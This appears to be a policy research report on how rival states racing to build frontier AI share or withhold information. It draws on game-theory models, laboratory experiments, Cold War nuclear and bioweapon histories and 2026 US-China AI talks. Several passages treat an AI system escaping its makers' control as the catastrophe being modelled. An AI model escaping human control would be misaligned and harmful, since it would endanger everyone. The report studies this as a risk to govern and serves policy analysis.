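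Hasani Balyani and colleagues report that participants in laboratory versions of the game reveal less as their interests diverge, as the theory predicts, but often more than it allows. The researchers also had language models play the sender. At a bias of 0.12, the theory allows messages to carry 18% of the information about the true value, but the messages of seven models carried about 82%. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, which a receiver who knows the bias can subtract. The theory may describe governments better, because they have more at stake than laboratory participants and more practice at withholding information.

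The limit applies only to claims that the receiver cannot check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose a government wants its rival to be more cautious and is known to have results that the rival could check. If the results showed the highest possible danger, the government would publish them. The rival would therefore take silence as a sign of lower danger, so a government with the next most alarming results would publish too, and so on down the scale. This can reveal the truth even when the two sides' interests are far apart. It fails if the government can plausibly claim to have no results, or if publishing them would harm the government in other ways.

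Sharing evidence of risk is particularly likely to reveal sensitive information in AI, because a convincing demonstration that a system can escape control also shows what the system can do. A rival that sees the demonstration might learn how far ahead or behind it is.

### Knowing how close a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this second kind of information can increase the danger. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

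A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is enmity, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, so none of them misjudges the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows the capabilities of all. Their formulas give these chances of disaster with two teams.

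| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams do not know their own capability, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would make the difference between winning and losing. The researchers compared this to AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The description fits companies that already have powerful systems less well.

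The comparison between the last two columns is more relevant today. If each team knows only its own capability, it cuts corners if it is weak but can be careful if it is strong. Disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. If each team also knows the other's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, however capable they both are. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Two strong teams can therefore be in great danger just because each knows that the other is strong.

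Revealing capabilities helps when enmity and μ are both low, as in the third row, because the teams are then more likely to discover a gap large enough for the leader to be careful. At an enmity of 0.5, revealing capabilities is safer when μ is below about 1.7 and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, State i wins with probability

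e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), kᵢ and kⱼ are the two states' scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. Low decisiveness means that luck matters a lot, and as m becomes very large the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues studied.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a tiny lead guarantees victory. Two states that know they are level then have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. If the result depends mostly on luck, cutting corners gains them little, and they quickly become more careful. In the paper's main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, revealing capabilities makes the race safer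 when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

They also consider what happens if the loser's safety choices affect the risk too. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know, because a state that invests in safety slows itself down but controls only part of the risk. A similar change in the previous section gave well-informed states a reason to stay out of the race, but in this model states can choose only how carefully to race.

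Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with several Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Accurate information about the Soviet Union might have prevented some of this buildup, but the buildup continued after the error came to light.

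In the space race, by contrast, learning of a rival's progress sped up the competition. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed everyone how far the Soviets had got, and the United States hurried to put up its own satellite, which it did four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons program secret and built six weapons without setting off a race with its rivals, who did not know how far behind they were.

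Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. But they suggest that the effect of sharing information depends on what a state learns. News that a rival is far behind, or is not racing at all, can reassure a state, while news that the rival is close can alarm it. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing to promote the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

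Decisiveness is hard to measure for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to rise as the route to a technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the route was much clearer, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. If progress in AI becomes more predictable, information about how close the rivals are could become more dangerous.

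In both models, states choose their safety levels once and cannot react to each other later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can react, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The effect of a government revealing how advanced its systems are therefore depends on whether the two sides already have an arrangement that lets them respond to each other. News of a close rival may just make both hurry unless they have such an arrangement, in which case it could show each that the other is keeping its promise.

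### A danger point that nobody can locate

Information about the danger itself can also change how people with conflicting interests behave. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 each and up to 10 more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few, a "catastrophe" cost every member €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

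Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. The number of chips needed was either exactly 150, or equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. The loss was either exactly €15, or anywhere from €10 to €20.

| What the players did not know | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Number of chips needed | 0 of 10 | 77 |
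| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold at which the catastrophe would begin, but not when they were uncertain only about how bad it would be. The players who didn't know the threshold contributed too little even though they proposed higher targets, of about 166 chips. When the threshold was known, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged, whereas 82% contributed less than they had pledged when only the threshold was uncertain. As in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, the players' attitudes to risk did not explain their behavior.

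The incentives explain it, because uncertainty about the number of chips needed turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the others have contributed 135, a player can prevent a €15 loss by contributing the last 15 chips for €6. If the number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. An expensive chip then costs the buyer €1 and is worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, so the group gains €2 but the buyer loses €0.80.

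Knowing the threshold does not guarantee success, because one person can ruin the result for everyone. Both groups that failed despite having full information did so because a single player contributed far less than they had pledged.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg asked how much uncertainty is too much. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer regardless, so its net cost is €0.95. It is worth buying if €15 divided by the width of the uncertain range is at least €0.95, so the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide. They compared five versions of the game, with ten groups in each.

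| Chips needed | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the third row, catastrophe occurred every time. Behavior therefore changed sharply near the predicted line. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would not have prevented any catastrophes, but narrowing it further to 10 would have made a large difference.

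Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning partway through a game can restore cooperation. They had 240 people play in groups of six for ten rounds. In some groups, the players at first knew only that the amount they had to contribute was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups learned that it was between $108 and $132, and others that it was between $84 and $156. Only the narrower range increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, and it did not do so reliably.

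Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would escape control, so governments more closely resemble the groups that failed. Agreeing that losing control would be terrible may do little to restrain them if each can believe that one more step is probably safe. Evidence about where the danger begins could be more useful than more evidence of how bad it would be, but it might have no visible effect until it became quite precise.

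The size of the catastrophe still matters, because in Barrett and Dannenberg's formula a larger loss widens the range of uncertainty that players can tolerate. If catastrophe cost each player €100 instead of €15, they could tolerate a range up to 105 chips wide, so even the range from 100 to 200 would leave them with a coordination game. A government that regarded loss of control as bad enough might therefore hold back without knowing exactly where the danger began. The experiments did not test losses that large.

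The game also differs from an AI race in how the players reach the danger. Catastrophe in the game depends on the total that ten people contribute, and nobody wins a prize for contributing less than the others. In frontier AI, one state could cross the danger point alone, and it might expect to gain an advantage over its rivals just before doing so.

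## How to tell a mistake from an interest

A government that crossed the danger point may have believed that point was further off, or it may have known the risk and kept going for the advantage. Other states would see the same data centers and the same new system in either case, so they need other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Observers can ask whether the state changes its decision when new evidence of danger appears, and whether it does so when others offer it payment or proof that its rival has stopped. They can also ask whether it seeks or avoids evidence of danger, and how much danger its officials estimated in private records.

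### What each cause predicts

The table shows how the answers should differ for the two invented states. State A appears twice, once when it wrongly believes the risk is 2% and once when it knows the risk is 20% but expects its rival to build. The first two columns assume that no rival is building.

| | Honest mistake (State A, believing 2%) | Different interests (State B, knowing 20%) | Distrust (State A, knowing 20%) |
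|---|---|---|---|
| Sees strong evidence that the risk is 20% | Stops | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Sees proof that its rival has stopped | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Stops |
| Receives a large enough payment | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Looks for evidence of danger | Has reason to | Has little reason to | Has more reason to watch its rival |
| Private estimate of the risk | 2% | 20% | 20% |

Offering to pay a state to stop reveals the least about its motives. The mistaken State A expects to gain 8 by going ahead, so it would stop for anything above 8, and State B would stop for anything above 10. A distrustful State A that knows the risk, and whose rival is building, expects −18 if it builds and −26 if it holds back, so it too would stop for a little more than 8. An observer who saw all three accept would learn how much each required but very little about why each had wanted to go ahead. Proof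 that a rival is holding back is more informative, because only the distrustful state responds to it.

If a state reverses its decision as soon as it sees strong evidence, it was probably mistaken before. If it carries on, the reason is less clear. In the earlier example, one worrying test raises a government's risk estimate only from 1% to 3%, so it may continue in good faith. State B, however, would stop if the evidence pointed to a 40% risk. An observer therefore needs to know how far the state's own estimate moved, as well as what the state did.

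Whether a state looks for evidence depends partly on what the evidence is worth to it. Suppose a government thinks a new system is 90% likely to be harmless and 10% likely to carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, which averages out to State A's 2%. With State A's payoffs, going ahead without a test is worth 8. If a test could show which kind of system it was, the state would build only the harmless kind, for an average of 0.9 × 10, or 9, so the test is worth 1. State B would build either kind, so the same test is worth nothing to it. State B might still study the danger to reduce it or to satisfy critics, so safety research does not prove that a state is ready to stop.

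Private estimates are the most direct evidence, because officials writing for their colleagues have less reason to misstate their views. But governments keep these estimates secret for decades, and officials seldom write down a probability. Some also write memos to justify a decision already made.

### A similar test in auctions

Economists face the same problem when they want to know whether bidders disagree about the facts or want different things. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber, 1982) sets out a general model that includes common and private values as special cases. A careful bidder for a common-value item takes into account that winning means everyone else's estimate was lower. The more rivals there are, the more strongly winning suggests that the bidder's own estimate was too high.

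Suppose bidders know little about an oil tract's value beyond their own estimates, whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 with two bidders, 1.03 with four and 1.87 with twenty. A careful bidder should reduce its estimate by the corresponding amount. Someone bidding for a painting to hang at home has no such reason to reduce theirs.

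Philip Haile, Han Hong and Matthew Shum turned this difference into a statistical test in *Nonparametric Tests for Common Values in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2003). They used the bids to work out what each bidder must have thought winning was worth, then compared these values across auctions with different numbers of bidders. Checking whether the bids themselves fell as rivals multiplied would not have been enough, because competition pushes bids up. For example, if private values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, a bidder who values the item at 60 should bid 30 against one rival and 45 against three.

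They applied the test to two kinds of US Forest Service timber sales. In "scaled" sales, the buyer pays for each unit of timber after cutting it, so misjudging the amount of wood costs the buyer little. They found no evidence of common values in these sales. In lump-sum sales, the buyer pays a fixed amount whatever the forest contains, so bidders have more reason to worry that they have overestimated the timber. The evidence for common values in these sales was mixed.

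Oil leases are the standard example of a common value, but they too were hard to test. Compiani, Haile and Santanna's *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry* found common values in US offshore auctions. The bidders' caution was hard to see until the analysis allowed for differences between tracts that the companies knew about and the researchers did not. A promising tract attracts more bidders and higher bids, which can hide that each bidder has become more cautious.

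A government that worries about a danger to everyone should likewise be more cautious when a larger number of capable states have examined a project and declined it, but one that wants the project for its own reasons need not be. A government that naively takes its own estimate at face value would not become more cautious either, and many participants in Louis's experiment were naive in this way. Growing caution is therefore good evidence that a state treats the danger as shared, but a lack of it could result from either a private motive or poor reasoning.

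The auction researchers also had many sales to compare, whereas a government makes few decisions of this kind. In a race, more rivals give a government a reason to hurry, just as they give a private-value bidder a reason to bid higher. A promising technology may both attract more states and make each one more eager, as a promising oil tract does with oil companies.

### What blurs the tests

Motivated belief makes an interest look like a mistake. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) explains how it can spread. The people in Bénabou's model enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure, so they are tempted to ignore bad news, even though doing so may lead to a bad decision. Denial spreads when it harms other people. If someone's colleagues will continue a failing project whatever happens, facing the facts causes that person dread and does little good. Bénabou finds that delusion in a hierarchy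 spreads from leaders to subordinates, because subordinates have to live with what the leaders do.

The race model in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests the same thing could happen between states. Suppose State A thinks the risk is 5% when it is 20%. If its rival holds back, learning the true risk is worth 10 to State A, because it would stop and get 0 instead of building alone and getting −10. If its rival builds, State A does better by building at either level of risk, so learning the true risk would not change its decision and would only be unpleasant.

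A government in denial would explain away new evidence, avoid tests and record a low estimate of the danger in its private files. Its records would be hard to tell from those of an honestly mistaken government. One clue might be that its estimate fell when the potential gains grew, even though the technology had not changed. Paying it to hold back could also raise its estimate, because it would no longer need to believe that the system was safe.

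Some governments know the truth and misstate it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than 40. They may still fail to agree, because each has private information about its strength and resolve and can get better terms by misrepresenting it. Asking a state what it would accept therefore does not solve the problem.

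The same incentive arises when states offer to pay another state to stop a dangerous AI project. Once State A knows the risk, it would hold back without payment if no rival were building. But if it saw other states pay State B more than 10 to stop, it could profit by claiming to be just as willing to gamble. To avoid punishment, State B may do the opposite and claim that it considers its system safe, because other states would respond more angrily if it admitted accepting a danger to them. Fearon argues that states can make their claims believable by taking actions that a bluffing state would be unwilling to take.

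Mistakes are also harder to tell from interests when parts of a government disagree about the risk. If the safety agency puts it at 20% and the military puts it at 2%, a historian who found only the agency's papers would conclude that the state knowingly accepted the danger, and one who found only the military's would conclude that it made a mistake. The historian needs to know which estimate the person who made the decision believed.

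Three Cold War decisions show how the tests work when historians can read much of what officials wrote. In each, a government went ahead with something that others thought too dangerous, though none involved a machine that could act against its makers' wishes.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and American officials began to consider a weapon hundreds of times more powerful, which they called the Super. A memorandum by the Atomic Energy Commission, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, described a bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

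The commission sought advice from the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Eight of its nine members met on October 29 and 30, and all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon. They estimated that a determined program had "a better than even chance" of producing it within five years. They also warned that its power had no natural limit, because designers could always add more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen.

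Six of the eight wanted the United States to give up the Super unconditionally. They thought the danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage, and that the Soviet Union might not be able to build one within a decade. If it built and used one, they wrote, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be as effective a reply as a Super. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also called the Super an evil thing, but they would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to pledge not to develop it. Even without inspections, they argued, existing instruments could probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

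The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the project. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, told the secretary of defense in November that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. On January 31, 1950, President Truman announced that work would continue. According to a later account by Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build the weapon and, when they said yes, replied that the United States had no choice.

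Truman and the committee disagreed mainly about what would happen if the United States went without the hydrogen bomb. These records do not suggest that he thought it less destructive than the scientists did. In the decision rule, the committee gave holding back a fairly high value of O, because it believed atomic bombs would still protect the country, while the Joint Chiefs gave it a very low one. Part of the disagreement was moral, since the committee's majority did not want the country to own what might become "a weapon of genocide." But the two sides also disagreed about a question of fact, whether atomic bombs could deter a country with hydrogen bombs, and one of them may have been wrong.

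Truman never proposed the pledge to Moscow, so nobody learned whether an offer of mutual restraint would have changed the decision. In 1952 another panel under Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first test and seeking a ban on such tests. The government went ahead on November 1 of that year with a 10.4-megaton test called Mike.

McGeorge Bundy, a historian who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, considered this a missed chance. Andrei Sakharov, who started work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948, was much more doubtful. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, Truman's distrust was well founded, and the two governments were not simply cautious states that had misread each other.

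Evidence that the bomb would work did change some opponents' minds. The design the committee considered in 1949 proved impractical, but in early 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a better one, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. He testified in 1954 that the new program was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against it. The weapon had become more likely and therefore more dangerous, so his earlier opposition must have rested partly on doubts that it was feasible. He may also have reasoned that Soviet scientists could find the same design.

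The committee underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb containing thermonuclear fuel in August 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Even so, Herbert York, a physicist who had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's opposition had been basically correct. His view depends on how safe the United States would have been with atomic bombs alone, the same question that divided the committee from the Joint Chiefs. The tests therefore point to distrust and different views of what was at stake, rather than to a mistake about the weapon's destructive power.

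### Castle Bravo, 1954

On March 1, 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen device on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The device's designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual yield was 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to the lithium fuel, which added far more to the yield than expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands more than 100 miles away, exposing about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. It also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September.

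The Castle Bravo test appears to be a clear case of honest misjudgment, but underestimating the yield may not have been the main mistake. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), a history written for the US Defense Department, found that the bomb's designers had considered 15 megatons possible. On February 18, the designers sent the test's scientific leaders an upper limit for the yield, which they did not expect it to reach but said safety planning should allow for. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told his staff to plan for an even larger explosion when protecting personnel.

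Kunkle and Ristvet put more weight on an error about fallout. After the Mike test in 1952, researchers could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris. Planners concluded that the rest had risen into the stratosphere, where it would spread out and lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. They knew they had little data, so they widened their safety margins for Bravo. They assumed that dangerous fallout could continue for 12 hours instead of 6 and included smaller particles, which doubled the area they considered hazardous.

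At the midnight briefing before the test, they discussed Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 125 miles away. They expected fallout to take 12 to 15 hours to reach it, which put it just beyond their limit. But debris from the high part of the cloud fell on Rongelap the same day. Alvin Graves, the test's scientific director, wrote that month that the facts of Bravo did not support the theory that no significant fallout comes from the stratosphere.

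Kunkle and Ristvet believe that Bravo would have contaminated Rongelap even at its predicted yield. They point to Union, a 7-megaton test in April whose cloud rose almost as high and spread almost as wide as Bravo's. The comparison is inconclusive. By their own figures, Union gave Rongelap less than 2% of Bravo's dose, though Union took place on a barge in deep water, which threw up less solid debris, and the winds were different that day.

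The planners had looked for evidence of danger before the test. In December 1953 the task force's commander, General Percy Clarkson, withdrew a report warning that large explosions might set off typhoons, after scientists found errors in it. Later accounts treat this as suppression of a warning, but Graves thought that withdrawing the report was too drastic. He asked the US Weather Bureau to review it and ordered a study during the tests, which found no significant effect on the weather.

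The planners also accepted some danger knowingly. They had developed a way to test on barges partly to reduce local fallout, and they used it for four of the six explosions in the series. They put Bravo on a reef because the experiment needed more measuring instruments than a barge could hold. Dropping the device from an aircraft would have reduced the fallout much more, but it would have ruined the measurements, and taking off near Honolulu with an unproven device was also dangerous. The planners wanted the data, while the islanders would bear much of the harm if the fallout estimates were wrong. The planners made an honest error, but their willingness to risk it may have depended on who would be harmed.

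Officials responded to the new evidence by changing how they tested, but they kept testing. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) records that the military expanded the danger zone around the site from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles. The original zone was meant to keep foreign observers away and had little to do with fallout. By May 14 there had been five more explosions, including ones of 11 and 13.5 megatons. Graves and Ogle did cancel one device that could have been the largest the United States ever tested, because Bravo's success had made its design obsolete and they saw too little justification for firing it.

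An official *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956) shows how the government responded to proposals for mutual restraint. On February 5, before Bravo, Thomas Murray of the Atomic Energy Commission suggested a moratorium on large tests. On April 2, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for all countries to stop testing. In early April, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles proposed that the president explore an end to hydrogen bomb tests.

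On April 30, 1954, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium on nuclear testing in *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. They believed the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union and feared that Moscow would use a moratorium to catch up and then break it. The National Security Council's *Proposal for an International Moratorium on Future Tests of Nuclear Weapons* records that in late May the president's security advisers had a Defense Department report against a moratorium. Dulles himself recommended against one on June 23, and the council agreed the next day.

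Bravo therefore involved two decisions with different causes. The planners exposed the islanders mainly because they misunderstood fallout, so sharing better science might have prevented the accident at Rongelap. The government continued testing after it understood fallout better because it wanted to keep its lead and did not trust the Soviet Union to observe a moratorium.

Public statements about the accident were much less reliable than private ones. On March 31 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the wind had not followed the forecast. On April 9 the task force informed his agency that the wind had differed only slightly from the forecast. The National Security Archive calls his press conference generally misleading. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that he may have relied on early reports of an unusually narrow strip of fallout, which only a change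 in the wind could have explained. A historian who had only Strauss's statement might blame the accident on bad luck instead of a mistaken theory.

Historians also disagree about how excusable the mistake was. Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Department, emphasize the safety margins and the accuracy of the wind forecast. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of science quoted by the National Security Archive, calls the test "a cautionary tale about hubris and incompetence." He thinks people who did not know the size or effects of a bomb should have been much more reluctant to explode it. Both accounts are consistent with an honest error.

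### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons program on November 25, 1969, and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning such weapons, on April 10, 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975. Meanwhile, the Soviet program grew. According to CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, the Communist Party Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing.

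Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities in the expanded program, plus almost 50 other institutes and factories working under civilian cover. Soviet leaders cannot have honestly believed that the treaty allowed this, because they hid the program from the other parties. Internal documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that they were still debating how to maintain the cover-up in the last years of the Cold War.

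They may have been mistaken about the United States instead. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that after 1969 a double agent told Moscow that the American program was continuing in secret. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether American intelligence was too clever when it deceived the Soviets. The title refers to Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked for the Americans.

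In their history of the Soviet program, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that such stories may have encouraged it, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). They think that, at the very least, a false belief that the Americans were making more anthrax seems to have led Moscow to make more of its own. That part of the buildup resembles Jervis's spiral, except that American intelligence deliberately helped create the misperception.

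The false reports do not easily explain the whole program. Soviet work on biological weapons had begun in the 1920s. CISSM attributes the program's survival after the treaty largely to a small group of scientists, who had their own interest in a well-funded secret program. If Soviet leaders had mainly feared American cheating, they would have had a strong reason to want inspections. The British draft of the treaty provided for on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union left them out of the text they negotiated. The Soviet government generally resisted foreign inspectors in this period, so its resistance does not prove that it already planned to cheat. But without inspections, it could not expose a secret American program or be caught running its own.

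In April 1979, anthrax escaped by accident from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued the program, even though it had learned that its weapons could kill its own citizens. This suggests that it accepted the risk. But the accident was a much smaller loss than the global catastrophe that frontier AI might cause, so the case does not show how the same leaders would have responded to a threat to their own survival.

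After a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons program defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed details of the program, the two sides began to visit each other's facilities. These visits were the closest thing to a test of whether distrust was driving the program. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of its civilian branch, toured American sites in December 1991. He later wrote that he found no offensive program there, and he resigned soon after returning home. Proof of American restraint seems to have mattered to him, but it did not immediately end the program, which continued under the Russian government at least into the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

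This persistence suggests that distrust was not the only cause, although the Soviet state was collapsing at the time and some officials may have kept the program going without the leadership's approval. The most important facilities were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg and Zilinskas published their history in 2012. Historians therefore know much more about what the program produced than about what Soviet leaders believed the United States was doing when they approved it in 1971.

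## What the United States and China say and do about AI risk

Historians of the Cold War cases could read secret memos and the minutes of closed meetings. Outsiders studying the United States and China in 2025 and 2026 have to rely on speeches, official statements, trade rules and news reports. From these they can learn a fair amount about what each government hopes to gain from AI and how it regards the other, less about how dangerous each thinks AI is, and very little about how much risk each would accept.

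### The Washington summit

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again in Miami in December, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Several events drew attention to AI risk before the Washington summit. Amodei announced his precautionary slowdown that month and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. ABC News reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back his company's AI development, and that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at 10%.

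On September 18, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly caused a military confrontation. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the US-China AI talks, retells the episode. In the spring, an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

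Two days after CNN's story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer negotiated with Vice Premier He Lifeng for eight hours in New York. Huxiu infers from the dates that the cargo ship led to the agreement on AI incidents, but notes that neither government has connected the two. China's Commerce Ministry said the talks included the first dialogue on AI under the countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

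On September 24, the day the leaders met at the White House, Trump posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is." The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control." Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" while playing down the need to slow development.

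The two governments then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly.

| | White House, September 25 | Chinese State Council, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
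| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |

Trump prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence", so the White House text does not refer only to systems that surpass people. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. This minor difference shows that the two governments' accounts of an agreement may not match.

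Neither passage limits what either country may build. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. In late September, according to Huxiu, the channel was still only a concept, and the governments had not settled who would decide what counted as a serious threat to national security. On October 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

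Any of the invented states in this report could have signed this agreement. The mistaken State A would expect to use the channel rarely, State B would lose little by receiving warnings, and a distrustful State A would welcome any news of its rival's projects. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of why either government is building frontier AI. A report sent through the channel could be stronger evidence if a government used it to disclose a failure that made its own systems look dangerous.

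### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the dialogue more fully on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He then warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

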